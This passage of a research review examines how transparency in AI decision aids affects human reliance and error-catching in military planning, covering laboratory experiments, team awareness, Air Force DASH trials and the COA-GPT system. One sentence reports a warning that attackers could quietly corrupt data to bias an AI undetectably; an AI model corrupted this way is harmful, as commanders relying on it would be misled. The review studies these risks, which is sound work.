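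Transparency reduced some of this caution. People with the more transparent display used the calculator less and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions, but their accuracy did not improve. Loft and colleagues count the saved time as a benefit, which is fair as long as accuracy holds. But increased checking accompanied better rejection of wrong advice in risky cases, so a display that reduces checking could make decisions worse if its information were less trustworthy than in this experiment.

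The effect of stakes has not been consistent. In the 2025 paper, Tatasciore and colleagues again tied larger losses to some missions and found no effect on accuracy or on how often people asked for more information. Participants in that experiment had no calculator, so perhaps higher stakes help only when people have an independent way to check.

### Confidence displays

A confidence figure is the easiest form of transparency to add, since it takes a single line. In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 participants saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The researchers explained that "highly" meant 90 percent and "somewhat" meant 60 percent, and the labels were accurate. Participants who saw the labels made no better decisions overall than the 64 who did not, and the labels did not make the transparent display more useful.

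People did use the labels. The table shows their choices with each label, averaged over both displays. The last two columns use the 90 and 60 percent figures.

| Aid's stated confidence | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected | Right decisions | Right decisions from accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (90%) | 91% | 64% | 88% | 90% |
| Somewhat (60%) | 87% | 74% | 82% | 60% |

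People checked the aid's recommendations less when it was highly confident, and they missed more of its errors. When it was only somewhat confident, they caught more errors but also rejected more good advice and took longer, about 12 seconds instead of 10. The confidence labels changed how willing people were to agree but did not make them better at telling which recommendations were wrong. On the high-confidence missions, people would have done slightly better by accepting every recommendation.

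Evidence from pilots is more favorable but still mixed. McGuirl and Sarter studied pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its general reliability. But many of them disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low, even though it was sometimes right.

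These results are consistent with the earlier finding that uncertainty information helped people reject bad plans. The displays in the earlier experiments pointed to a particular factor or assumption, whereas a label such as "somewhat confident" applies to the whole recommendation, so people can't tell which part to check.

### The position and timing of information

In Skraaning and Jamieson's nuclear control-room experiments, operators did better with information next to the equipment than on separate screens, but the type of automation also changed.

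A more recent experiment with professionals found a drawback to transparency even without a separate control room with many screens. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 qualified U.S. Army aviators perform four tasks at once in a simulation. Software estimated their workload and took over a task when the estimate indicated that they needed relief. The display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions in some sessions, but not in others. The experiment also varied whether the software offered help or imposed it.

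The transparent display increased the aviators' workload and made them less efficient at multitasking. They understood the situation and anticipated events better with the opaque display. Trust depended mainly on whether they could decline the help. The best combination was an opaque display with voluntary help, and the worst was a transparent display with forced help.

These aviators did not have to judge a recommendation. An explanation of why the software had taken over a task could do little to help them with their remaining tasks, and it competed with those tasks for their visual attention. The experiment therefore gives little reason to hide the assumptions behind a course of action from a planner. It applies better to live operations, where an officer is already watching several things at once.

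Format may matter as much as position. Gegoff's participants took an average of 13.5 seconds to make correct decisions with high transparency and 18 seconds with medium, even though the high-transparency display contained more information. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the faster decisions to the icons and bar graphs, since earlier displays had mostly used text. The high-transparency graph also showed the results of some arithmetic that participants would otherwise have had to do themselves.

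Some information need not appear on the screen during the task. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) used a simplified exercise in avoiding collisions at sea. In the first experiment, people who learned beforehand which features of the situation the aid considered followed its advice more and performed better. This supports moving general knowledge into training. It does not show that people became better at spotting errors, because following a mostly correct aid more often improves performance by itself.

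### Letting operators choose the level of detail

Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with transparency at selected moments or on demand. The idea is attractive because people who ask for information presumably want to use it. In a 2025 paper, Tatasciore and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments with an aid that was right 80 percent of the time.

In the first, 73 students completed 150 missions: 100 with a display that the researchers assigned and 50 on which the students chose between low and high transparency. Before choosing, they had six seconds to look over the mission and rate its difficulty. They chose high transparency for 39 percent of these missions, although it took no extra time and cost no money. Twelve of the 73 never chose it. The missions for which students chose high transparency had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with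 3.9 for the others. When students could choose, their decisions were no more accurate than with an assigned display, and they reported more workload.

The second experiment removed the preview, and its 88 participants could call up the fuller display at any point in a mission. They did so 43 percent of the time, but having the option again did not improve their accuracy. They trusted the system more than with the fixed low-transparency display, so operators might like such a system without making better decisions.

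Fixed high transparency also brought little benefit in these experiments, so giving people a free choice had little to improve on. In the second experiment, fixed high transparency raised sensitivity only in a comparison of people who used the displays in their last 50 missions. They may have needed practice to read the graph efficiently, and trained operators might also choose more wisely. On-demand detail spares people from reading what they do not want, but no result from this series shows that they ask for it when they need it.

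In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), feedback meant to help people match their trust to the aid's ability did not make their use of the aid more accurate or add to the benefit of a transparent display.

### How a reason can sell a wrong answer

An explanation usually starts from the answer and presents whatever supports it. Someone who reads "the bridge is faster and carries 60 tonnes" can confirm both statements against the database and feel that they have checked the recommendation. But they have spent their time and attention on facts that favor the bridge, and the explanation leaves out the flood.

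Experiments outside the military have found this effect repeatedly. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer questions from a law school admission test, tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. People with AI advice did better than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations to the advice and its confidence figure did not increase this gain, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether right or wrong.

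In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) showed some participants an accurate and complete account of how a simple model worked. The model predicted apartment prices by adding up weighted features. Across several experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people found it easier to predict the output of a small model when they could see its workings. But seeing the workings also made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because the numbers distracted them from what was unusual about an apartment.

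Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In five studies with 731 participants, most of which involved finding the exit of a maze, overreliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much a correct answer paid. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided, as a highlighted path does by letting anyone see where it runs into a wall.

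Few reasons in military planning are as easy to check as a path through a maze. A staff officer can check the date of a survey in seconds but cannot quickly check a claim that the enemy will hold its reserve until dawn. Explanations should be safest when they lead to facts that can be checked quickly. Most participants in these studies were recruited online, and they differ from a military staff in much the same ways as the students described earlier. The tendency probably carries over, since it requires only a plausible reason and a reader with limited time, but its size in a military staff is unknown.

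### Advice from language models

A language model can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 80 online workers checked factual claims using either a model's explanations or a search engine. The workers were similarly accurate with both tools and faster with the explanations, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong.

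*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants that tested the effects of different features of a model's answer separately. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The finding about sources is more useful to designers, because sources give the reader something to check outside the explanation. For example, if an aid links its load limit to the 14-month-old survey, an engineer can see the survey's date.

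Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra text did not improve accuracy. Polish and detail are therefore poor signs of a sound plan when a staff uses a model to draft courses of action. Newer models make fewer simple factual errors than the models in these experiments, which leaves fewer to catch but makes people less likely to expect them.

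### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to make people think before the machine's answer can influence them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to change a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to ask for it. Participants accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that were best at preventing this. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more.

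*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the decide-first design on 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional finding first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it. If an aid is right nine times in ten, resisting its advice indiscriminately would do more harm than good.

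A headquarters staff could write down its preferred crossing and its main reason before opening the aid's ranking. This would take a few minutes of a day's planning and leave a record of any disagreement with the aid for the commander to examine. But an officer with thirty seconds to redirect aircraft has no time to decide alone first and then again with the aid's advice.

### Evidence for and against each option

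Another remedy is for the aid to stop making recommendations. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller (2023) proposes that an aid should instead help people test their own hypotheses by presenting evidence for and against each one. In the river-crossing example, the screen would list the evidence for and against the bridge and the ford without ranking them. Military staffs already compare courses of action in a similar way.

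Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built an aid that showed evidence for and against each hypothesis, and compared it with one that gave a recommendation and one that gave only an explanation. People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI, but they were slightly more likely than people given the recommendation to ignore the AI when they should have followed it. Si and colleagues tested a similar approach in which a language model argued both that a claim was true and that it was false. Seeing both arguments reduced overreliance but did not make people significantly more accurate than those using a search engine.

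In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), part of the Australian series, Gegoff and colleagues found that transparency information improved performance only when it accompanied a recommendation. People who got the analysis alone had to combine the factors themselves under a deadline. Removing the recommendation may suit a planning staff with hours to debate better than an operator with half a minute to choose a vehicle.

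### The conditions compared

In the table below, "moderate" means that several experiments agree or that one large experiment gave a clear result. "Weak" means a single experiment, a small sample or conflicting results. No row deserves a higher grade for military planning, because none of the experiments tested a working headquarters staff.

| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
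|---|---|---|
| Aid makes errors in its own reasoning | Transparency helps people accept good advice; no reliable change in rejecting bad advice | Moderate: six pooled experiments, one type of task |
| Aid is often wrong | Transparency stops people from wasting its good advice | Moderate: Gegoff and colleagues |
| Aid is nearly always right | No gain in catching its errors | Weak: few errors per person |
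| Short deadline | Transparency helps but does not make up for lost time | Weak: Tatasciore and Loft |
| Competing task | Faster decisions and more agreement in place of better accuracy | Weak: one experiment |
| Low attention control | No benefit from transparency | Weak: one experiment |
| High stakes | Transparency reduces checking without improving accuracy | Weak: Loft and colleagues; results on stakes conflict |
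| General confidence label | Shifts willingness to agree; no better judgment | Moderate for students; mixed for pilots |
| Operator chooses the level of detail | No gain in accuracy | Moderate, though the fixed display also helped little |
| Information on separate screens | Operators notice fewer irregularities | Weak: type of automation changed too |
| Explanations while handling several live tasks | More workload and poorer understanding | Weak: Vogl and colleagues, 24 aviators |
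| Fluent or detailed explanation that is hard to check | More acceptance of right and wrong advice | Moderate, from civilian tasks |
| Explanation that makes checking easy | Less acceptance of wrong advice | Moderate, mainly from mazes |
| User decides first | Less acceptance of wrong advice, sometimes of right advice too | Weak: two experiments with different costs |
| Evidence for and against, without a recommendation | Less overreliance; accuracy gains inconsistent | Weak: results conflict |

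## Team studies and the shared situational picture

Nearly all of these experiments tested one person using one aid, but many people work together to plan a military operation. A headquarters divides the planning among cells, which are groups of staff officers, and each cell handles one field. The intelligence cell estimates what the enemy will do, the movement cell chooses routes to suit that estimate, and the supply cell places fuel along the routes. Subordinate units then carry out the plan, sometimes after losing radio contact with the headquarters and with each other. If only one intelligence officer understands the reasoning behind an AI system's forecast, everyone else acts on the forecast without being able to question it.

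The National Academies committee therefore uses a separate term, team situation awareness, for the degree to which every member has the awareness their job requires. A team falls short of this standard if the intelligence cell has an accurate estimate that the supply cell needs but does not have.

### Same map, different understanding

A common operating picture gives people the same data, but not necessarily shared situation awareness. Shared mental models are knowledge that lasts longer than situation awareness and helps team members predict each other's actions. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) describes this knowledge as covering the equipment, the task, the members' strengths and weaknesses, and how their roles depend on each other.

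Suppose that on the night of a river crossing, the intelligence cell enters an assumption into an AI system: enemy vehicles will keep to the main road because the forest tracks are flooded. Based on this assumption, the system shades a wood on the far bank green and labels it "no enemy before 05:00." The supply cell sees only the shading and the label, concludes that somebody has searched the wood, and sends fuel trucks to arrive there at 03:00.

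At 22:00, a drone operator reports that the water has drained off the tracks, and the report appears on both cells' maps. The intelligence officer realizes that the enemy could now reach the wood by 02:00. The supply officer, who has been worrying about mud, takes the report as good news for the trucks.

| What people can share | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Access to the same information | Present: both cells have the green wood and the drone report |
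| Situation awareness | The same understanding of whatever matters to both | Missing: only the intelligence cell realizes that the forecast no longer holds |
| Mental models | Knowledge of equipment, task, colleagues and how roles depend on each other | Missing: the supply officer never learned that green shading is a forecast |

The two officers need to agree only on whether the wood will be safe at 03:00. The supply officer does not need to know the enemy's order of march, nor the intelligence officer the trucks' fuel consumption. The National Academies committee recommends displays that let people in one role look up what a piece of information means for another. For example, the same weather report may imply flight delays for an air operations officer and stranded supply vehicles for an army officer. Such a display could have shown the intelligence officer that the trucks were due to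 stop in the wood.

### How a stated assumption could help

If the label had read "no enemy before 05:00 if the forest tracks stay flooded," the supply officer could have predicted that the forecast would change once the water drained. Anyone with newer information about the tracks could have corrected the system, and the convoy commander could have received the reason along with the order. If the radio then failed and the convoy passed a dry track, its commander could decide to halt short of the wood, whereas a commander told only "wood clear until 05:00" would have no reason to stop.

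The commander's intent likewise remains useful after the detailed plan has failed. But a reason can be lost as people pass it on. A hurried officer who copies the forecast into an order may well leave out the condition, so the system should attach it to every copy of the forecast. A back brief would then show whether the convoy commander had understood the condition.

Some evidence suggests that individuals respond differently to a machine when it gives reasons. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which people complied twice as often with a route planner when they could see why it recommended rerouting a drone. Their compliance also no longer depended on how much they trusted the planner. These results are consistent with people responding to the reason itself, but they do not show that people judged better or that they could have passed the reason on to a colleague.

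### Unity of effort when communications fail

Madison and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory treat this as a problem of unity of effort, the principle that all parts of a force work toward a common objective. They divide it into three components: communication and coordination, shared mental models and situation awareness, and common goals for future operations. In today's army, common doctrine and training help soldiers predict what other units will do, and a single responsible commander is the last safeguard. The researchers expect AI to make unity of effort harder to maintain by shortening the time for decisions. They also expect more disruption of communications when dispersed units most need a common picture.

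McDowell and colleagues want planning software to help military units predict each other's actions when they cannot communicate. Their model is the 19th-century Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke, who selected and trained officers to be so interchangeable that they could do this. Each headquarters would run its own copy of the software, with linked plans for the units above and below it. When jamming cut the units off from each other, the copies would no longer have the same data, so each would estimate what the other units probably knew and which plan they would probably choose.

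In one of the paper's fictional scenarios, an officer under fire compares two plans. The cautious plan would achieve only part of the mission, but every unit is likely to choose it independently. The bolder plan would achieve the whole mission, but a distant battalion probably lacks the information to choose the same plan. The software shows the basis for this estimate, including the jamming range, the terrain and the battalion's sensors. The officer chooses the bolder plan only after a colleague gets a message through to the battalion.

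This example shows well what transparency could add, since the officer learns which missing message makes the bolder plan risky. However, the scheme depends on untested predictions about units that nobody can contact. Acting on a wrong prediction could be worse than assuming nothing about the battalion and choosing the cautious plan.

Madison and colleagues also describe OpsVision, an interface concept intended to support unity of effort. It would surround staff officers with three-dimensional maps and data in mixed reality, which places computer images in the user's physical surroundings. Controls and urgent data would be within arm's reach, and reference material would appear farther away, like the boards on a command post's walls. In "work mode," officers would concentrate on their own tasks. In "integration mode," they would gather around a common display, in person or remotely, to combine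 their results. The display would present information as a story, with an overview, a period of free exploration, and a conclusion with recommendations.

Madison and colleagues propose OpsVision but report no test with users, so their statement that it "enhances" shared awareness describes a design goal. The design also leaves the AI's own reasoning somewhat in the background. Its three core types of information are geospatial, temporal and contextual, with the last including intelligence reports, weather and rules of engagement. A label on the green wood could fit any of these types and still omit the assumption about the tracks. Presenting data as a story may make it easier to remember, but the experiments on persuasive explanations suggest that a coherent story could also make a wrong forecast easier to accept.

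The boards in OpsVision would update automatically, whereas staff now update many of theirs by hand. Automatic updates save work and keep everyone's data current. But an officer who updates an entry by hand has to notice the change and may mention it to the others. A designer could test whether teams with automatic boards miss more changes.

### Experiments with a synthetic teammate

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) studied three-member teams that flew a simulated drone and photographed targets, communicating only by text chat. The navigator told the pilot where to go and which speed and altitude limits applied. The pilot and the photographer agreed on settings for each photo, and the photographer then reported whether it was good.

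In the main experiment, 30 teams each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. In some teams, the pilot was a program built on a model of human thinking. In others, the pilot was a novice like the other two members, or an experimenter who followed a script to request and pass on information at the right moment.

The researchers measured team awareness by what the teams did rather than what members could recall. During each mission, they introduced "roadblocks," such as an unexpected new target, and recorded whether the team overcame them. SAGAT-style questions can show that two members hold different beliefs, while a roadblock shows whether the team as a whole noticed a change and responded. However, a team can overcome a roadblock because one alert member tells the others what to do.

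They had a separate measure for coordination. For each target, let *I* be the time at which the navigator gives the information, *N* the time at which the pilot and photographer negotiate the settings, and *F* the time of the photographer's feedback. The coordination score is

*κ* = (*F* − *I*)/(*F* − *N*).

If these events happen at minutes 0, 2 and 3, the score is 3/1 = 3. If the pilot and photographer negotiate at minute 0, before the navigator's information arrives at minute 1, the score is 2/3. A score below 1 therefore means the exchange happened in the wrong order. The researchers then examined how the score varied from target to target.

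They used this score in an earlier experiment in which every pilot was human but half the teams believed theirs was a program. The two groups did not differ significantly in coordination. People who believed they were working with a program gave it more suggestions, liked it more, and reported less workload in later missions. Some differences between human and synthetic pilots may therefore come from what people believe about their teammate.

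The main experiment produced these averages:

| Measure | Synthetic pilot | Novice human pilot | Expert human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| General status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

Teams with the synthetic pilot did about as well overall as teams with a novice, with no statistically significant difference in team scores, but they photographed targets less efficiently. The odds of overcoming a roadblock were about four times as high for teams with the expert as for teams with a novice, while teams with the synthetic pilot did not differ significantly from teams with a novice. The roadblock comparison is imperfect because a roadblock appeared only when a team reached a certain position, so teams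 did not all face the same number.

Cooke and colleagues attribute the weaker teamwork to a lack of "pushing," or sending teammates information before they ask for it. People on teams with the synthetic pilot gave fewer status updates and repeated their requests more often. But these teams began with only 5.5 inquiries about each other's status, against 14.2 for the novices' teams, which complicates this account. The human members also had message templates to help the program understand them, which may have discouraged other conversation.

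Those templates show how easily a machine can misinterpret messages. A pilot who receives a message about one target between two messages about the next may apply an altitude limit to the wrong target. The instructions also warned participants that the program would probably not recognize "haere" as the target "H-area." Today's language models handle spelling mistakes far better, but they could still attach a correct instruction to the wrong target.

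Before it worked with people, the program averaged 889 in 120 test runs with simple software partners, higher than the human pilots in the experiment. With human teammates, its average fell to 608. An armed force that tests a planning aid without a staff could similarly overestimate how well the aid will perform with one.

*Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* describes an analysis of the whole system, including the chat, the controls and the aircraft. Teams with a synthetic pilot acted more rigidly and reorganized less. A rigid team might follow a routine well but struggle when a new target appears.

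These results support the theory of interactive team cognition, which challenges part of the case for transparency. Cooke and colleagues argue that a team's thinking consists of its communication and coordination, and that these matter more for success than the knowledge its members hold. If they are right, an explanation on every officer's screen may help less than one timely message to the officer who needs it. The expert pilots raised team performance in this way, without a new display. But they also flew better, so their skill may account for some of the improvement.

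The experiment did not vary the synthetic pilot's transparency, so it cannot show what an explanation would have added. The displays in the two previous sections did vary in transparency, but mostly for people working alone. There is therefore very little direct evidence that transparent aids improve shared awareness across a staff. In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), McNeese, Demir and colleagues noted that researchers knew much less about people and autonomous agents working as coordinated units than about people using automation. In 2022, the National Academies committee still listed ways of improving shared awareness between people and AI as a research gap, and *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness* (2024) again called for deeper research.

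The committee cites studies in which shared awareness predicted how well human teams performed. These studies make shared awareness a reasonable goal for designers, but they do not show that an AI display can produce it. A direct test would give whole staffs the same aid with and without its assumptions displayed, change one of the facts behind a forecast, and ask each staff cell what would happen next.

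### Giving the software the commander's intent

Information also has to reach the AI. Suppose the brigade is crossing the river to block a road before dawn, and a neighboring brigade blocks the road during the crossing. A subordinate commander who knew the purpose would ask whether to continue, but an aid whose only task is to find the fastest crossing would keep trying to speed it up after it was no longer needed.

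With the planning tools that McDowell and colleagues propose, staff officers could state objectives and limits in ordinary language. A limit such as a minimum height above a mountain is fairly easy to turn into a rule, but a purpose is harder because it has to guide the aid in situations the commander did not describe. In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) list inferring human intentions for long-range planning as an open research problem.

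Madison, Novoseller and colleagues also point out that most methods for learning from human feedback either use one person or treat several people as one. In a headquarters, the supply officer may prefer the shortest route and the intelligence officer the best-hidden one. A system that averaged their preferences might produce a plan that neither would accept. It might also discard a warning, such as the engineer's about the flood, because only one person gave it. The researchers list handling conflicting feedback and critical information from a minority as unsolved problems.

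Intent also changes during an operation. Lu, Raghu and Zhang (2026) argue that because plans and priorities shift over a long series of actions, people and AI must keep their goals aligned throughout, and that agreeing with the system's individual outputs is not enough. Their paper is theoretical, but the problem would be acute for a headquarters that had lost contact, because its copy of the software might still be working from yesterday's intent. If the screen showed the purpose the software was working from and when somebody last confirmed it, the staff could at least see that it might be out of date.

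### One picture, one error

Headquarters that share an AI system could all make the same mistake. Suppose three headquarters each misjudge the enemy's route 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong at once in 1 case in 1,000 (0.1³). If they all rely on one system that is wrong 10 percent of the time, all three will be wrong at once in 100 cases in 1,000.

Real headquarters fall somewhere between these extremes, since they already share intelligence reports and doctrine. Let *p* be each headquarters' error rate and *s* the share of its errors that come from a fault common to all three. The other errors are independent. The chance that all three are wrong is then

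*sp* + (1 − *sp*) × [(1 − *s*)*p*/(1 − *sp*)]³.

With *p* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.5, the probability of a joint failure is about 0.05, or 50 cases in 1,000. That is about 50 times as likely as with independent errors, even though only half of the errors have a common cause. Agreement among the headquarters also becomes weaker evidence that they are right.

This conflicts with the goal of unity of effort, which requires headquarters to see the situation in the same way. McDowell and colleagues include such a failure in their fiction, though they use it to show how a system could learn. In the story, the enemy begins jamming much earlier than the force had planned for. After the mission, the software indicates that the enemy could not have done so from its known positions, and officers find a possible explanation only by searching the sensor data for anomalies. Another officer watches a "unity of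 effort meter" to check that the units are acting together. Such a meter could show perfect agreement even if every unit relied on the same wrong estimate.

If several headquarters use one fused picture, an enemy might mislead them all with a single false report. The National Academies committee warns that attackers who quietly corrupt the data entering a system could bias an AI in ways that are difficult to detect.

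Transparency can help if at least one unit has outside information. When every headquarters can see that a forecast assumes flooded tracks, the first patrol to find them dry can correct it for everyone. If no one has looked at the tracks, the stated reason will seem plausible at every headquarters, whether or not it is true. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues suggest giving some staff the job of checking incoming data for errors and deception. A force could also have one cell decide before it sees the system's estimate. For the wood on the far bank, that cell would need information from a patrol or another independent source, because checking the common map again would repeat the error.

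## Field trials of AI that drafts courses of action

The U.S. Air Force has tested AI planning tools with air battle managers, who might have to use them, in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Each experiment brings battle managers and software developers together in Las Vegas for about two weeks. Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, so they are much closer to a military staff than the students in most laboratory studies. The published results cover how fast the tools plan and how good the plans are, but not whether the battle managers understood the plans or caught the bad ones.

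### Ten plans in eight seconds

The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each sprint in 2025 dealt with one of them. U.S. and Canadian personnel took part in the first, in April, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). The second, in July, dealt with choosing which available weapon system should attack an identified target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that six companies and one military software team each built a tool for this decision. The developers first watched crews work without help, then revised their tools in response to the crews' comments. In the final runs, the Air Force compared crews working alone with crews using a tool.

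Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the series, told reporters that staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. That is about 400 times as many plans per minute, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Claude added that not all the AI's plans were viable. He gave The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* the example of a tool that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy skies. The weapon may suit the target in every other way, so a battle manager has to think of the weather to see the problem.

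Other accounts of the same sprint are hard to reconcile with Claude's. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Col. John Ohlund, who directs the program, said the tools were 16 times faster than people and made errors about as often. He also said that one fix to the algorithm in one company's tool would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. An airman who took part said the process took about 10 minutes without the tools. These figures may describe different tools or parts of the task.

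The tools often gave reasons for their rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that this made battle managers more confident. But none of the accounts describes a comparison with crews who did not see the reasons.

### What 97 percent viable means

The third sprint, in September 2025, was closer to the work of a planning staff. U.S., Canadian and British operators had to produce whole courses of action, such as rerouting aircraft whose home base was damaged or protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took around 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were "viable and tactically valid." The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options met that standard.

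Henley writes for the public affairs office of an Air Force wing, so the service running the program also published its results. The article does not define "viable and tactically valid," identify the judges or give the number of plans they scored. The phrase suggests that the forces could carry out the plan and that its tactics were sound, but such a plan could still be the wrong choice for a commander with different priorities.

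The comparison also favored the software in several ways, some of which Ohlund explained in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*:

- The 97 percent belongs to the best tool, while the 48 percent describes typical human performance.
- The best tool's makers had put all the data into a consistent format and translated the written guidance for their software.
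- The human planners had about 20 pages to absorb, an hour to solve the problems, and little experience with forces outside the Air Force. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training.
- The organizers deliberately put the human planners under stress.

Claude's example involved weather, which was largely missing from the third sprint because the simulation could not fully include it. Staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 percent score is little evidence that the tools had learned to match sensors to the weather. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. Her description fits the 97 percent score only if unfinished plans could count as viable.

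Both percentages cover plans that either the crews or the software wrote alone. They do not measure the quality of the final plans crews made with the software, or how many of its bad plans the crews rejected. Scores for those final plans would be much more useful for evaluating decision aids.

### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026, the Air Force linked three kinds of tools in sequence. Henley (2026) explains in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the first recommended what to do about a target, the second ranked the forces that could do it, and the third added the support those forces would need. One captain said his team used to take 50 minutes to an hour on a single tasking and could now complete five or six. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that analysis of the data was still under way.

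Linking tools makes mistakes harder to trace. If the first tool misjudges a target, the other two will build a detailed plan on the error. If each tool were right 97 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 91 percent of the time (0.97³). The crews saw the same interface whichever company's software was running. This made the tools easier to use, but to trace an error, the crews would need to see which tool had produced each part of the plan.

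Another round followed in July. Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, the U.S. Air Force announcement, quotes Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory as saying that a well-designed human-machine team can "free up an operator's cognitive resources." ExecutiveGov covered the announcement in September in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. The announcement includes a photograph of specialists analyzing workload data on July 22 but gives no workload figures. The Air Force also collected workload data in the second sprint of 2025, and its account of that sprint gives no figures either. None of these accounts mentions a measure of transparency.

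### How COA-GPT turns guidance into a plan

The companies in the DASH experiments are anonymous, and the accounts of the trials say little about how their software works. An earlier research system is better documented. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that newer ones have long since overtaken, to draft plans at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. The system works in five steps:

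1. A fixed prompt tells the model to act as a commander's assistant. It lists the orders the model may give and names the basic forms of attack and defense from military doctrine.
2. The user enters the objective, a description of the terrain, and the type and position of every friendly and enemy unit.
3. The model writes a plan with a name, a short overview and one order for each friendly unit.
4. Software draws the plan on a map. The user comments in ordinary language, and the model rewrites the plan.
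5. After the user approves the plan, the system simulates it several times and reports the losses and the score.

The scenario was an attack across a river with four bridges, in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*. The first comment was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to leave one bridge to a scout and send the other ground units against the enemy artillery in two groups. Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments for every plan to keep the comparison fair. The experiment therefore shows that the model could follow corrections, but it does not show whether a commander reading its plans would know what to correct.

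The best version of COA-GPT, which used human feedback, scored 3.4 percent below a human expert on average, and COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because each unit followed its first order to the end, while the expert could redirect units throughout the battle. The scoring awarded 10 points for destroying an enemy unit or advancing a unit over a bridge, and deducted 10 for losing a friendly unit. A plan could therefore offset heavy losses by destroying more enemy units, and a commander who saw only the total score would not know about those losses.

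The researchers prompted the model to write an overview explaining why its plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the alternatives, but not to give the plan's weakest assumption or the best reason to reject it. Such an overview resembles the one-sided explanations that led people to accept wrong answers in the experiments described earlier. The reasons it gives also may not be the ones behind the plan, a problem the next section discusses. The researchers scored the plans but did not test how readers responded to the overviews.

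In a broader research agenda, Madison and colleagues, including Goecks and Waytowich, list other ways to guide a planning system. Users could demonstrate what they want, correct an action directly, rate the results or forbid certain actions. Combining these methods in one system remains an open problem.

### Later systems and a harder test

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes the role of generative AI in operational planning as emerging. *IFPV* (2026) goes further than COA-GPT by dividing the planning among several cooperating AI agents and testing the plans against a simulated adversary. It reports 19.4 percent better mission success and 41.7 percent lower operational cost than a language model that plans in a single step.

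*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can define the problem before planning begins. Twenty models were given ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents. The models had to write a mission analysis, in which a staff sets out its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks. Another language model graded the results against 1,257 requirements written by experts.

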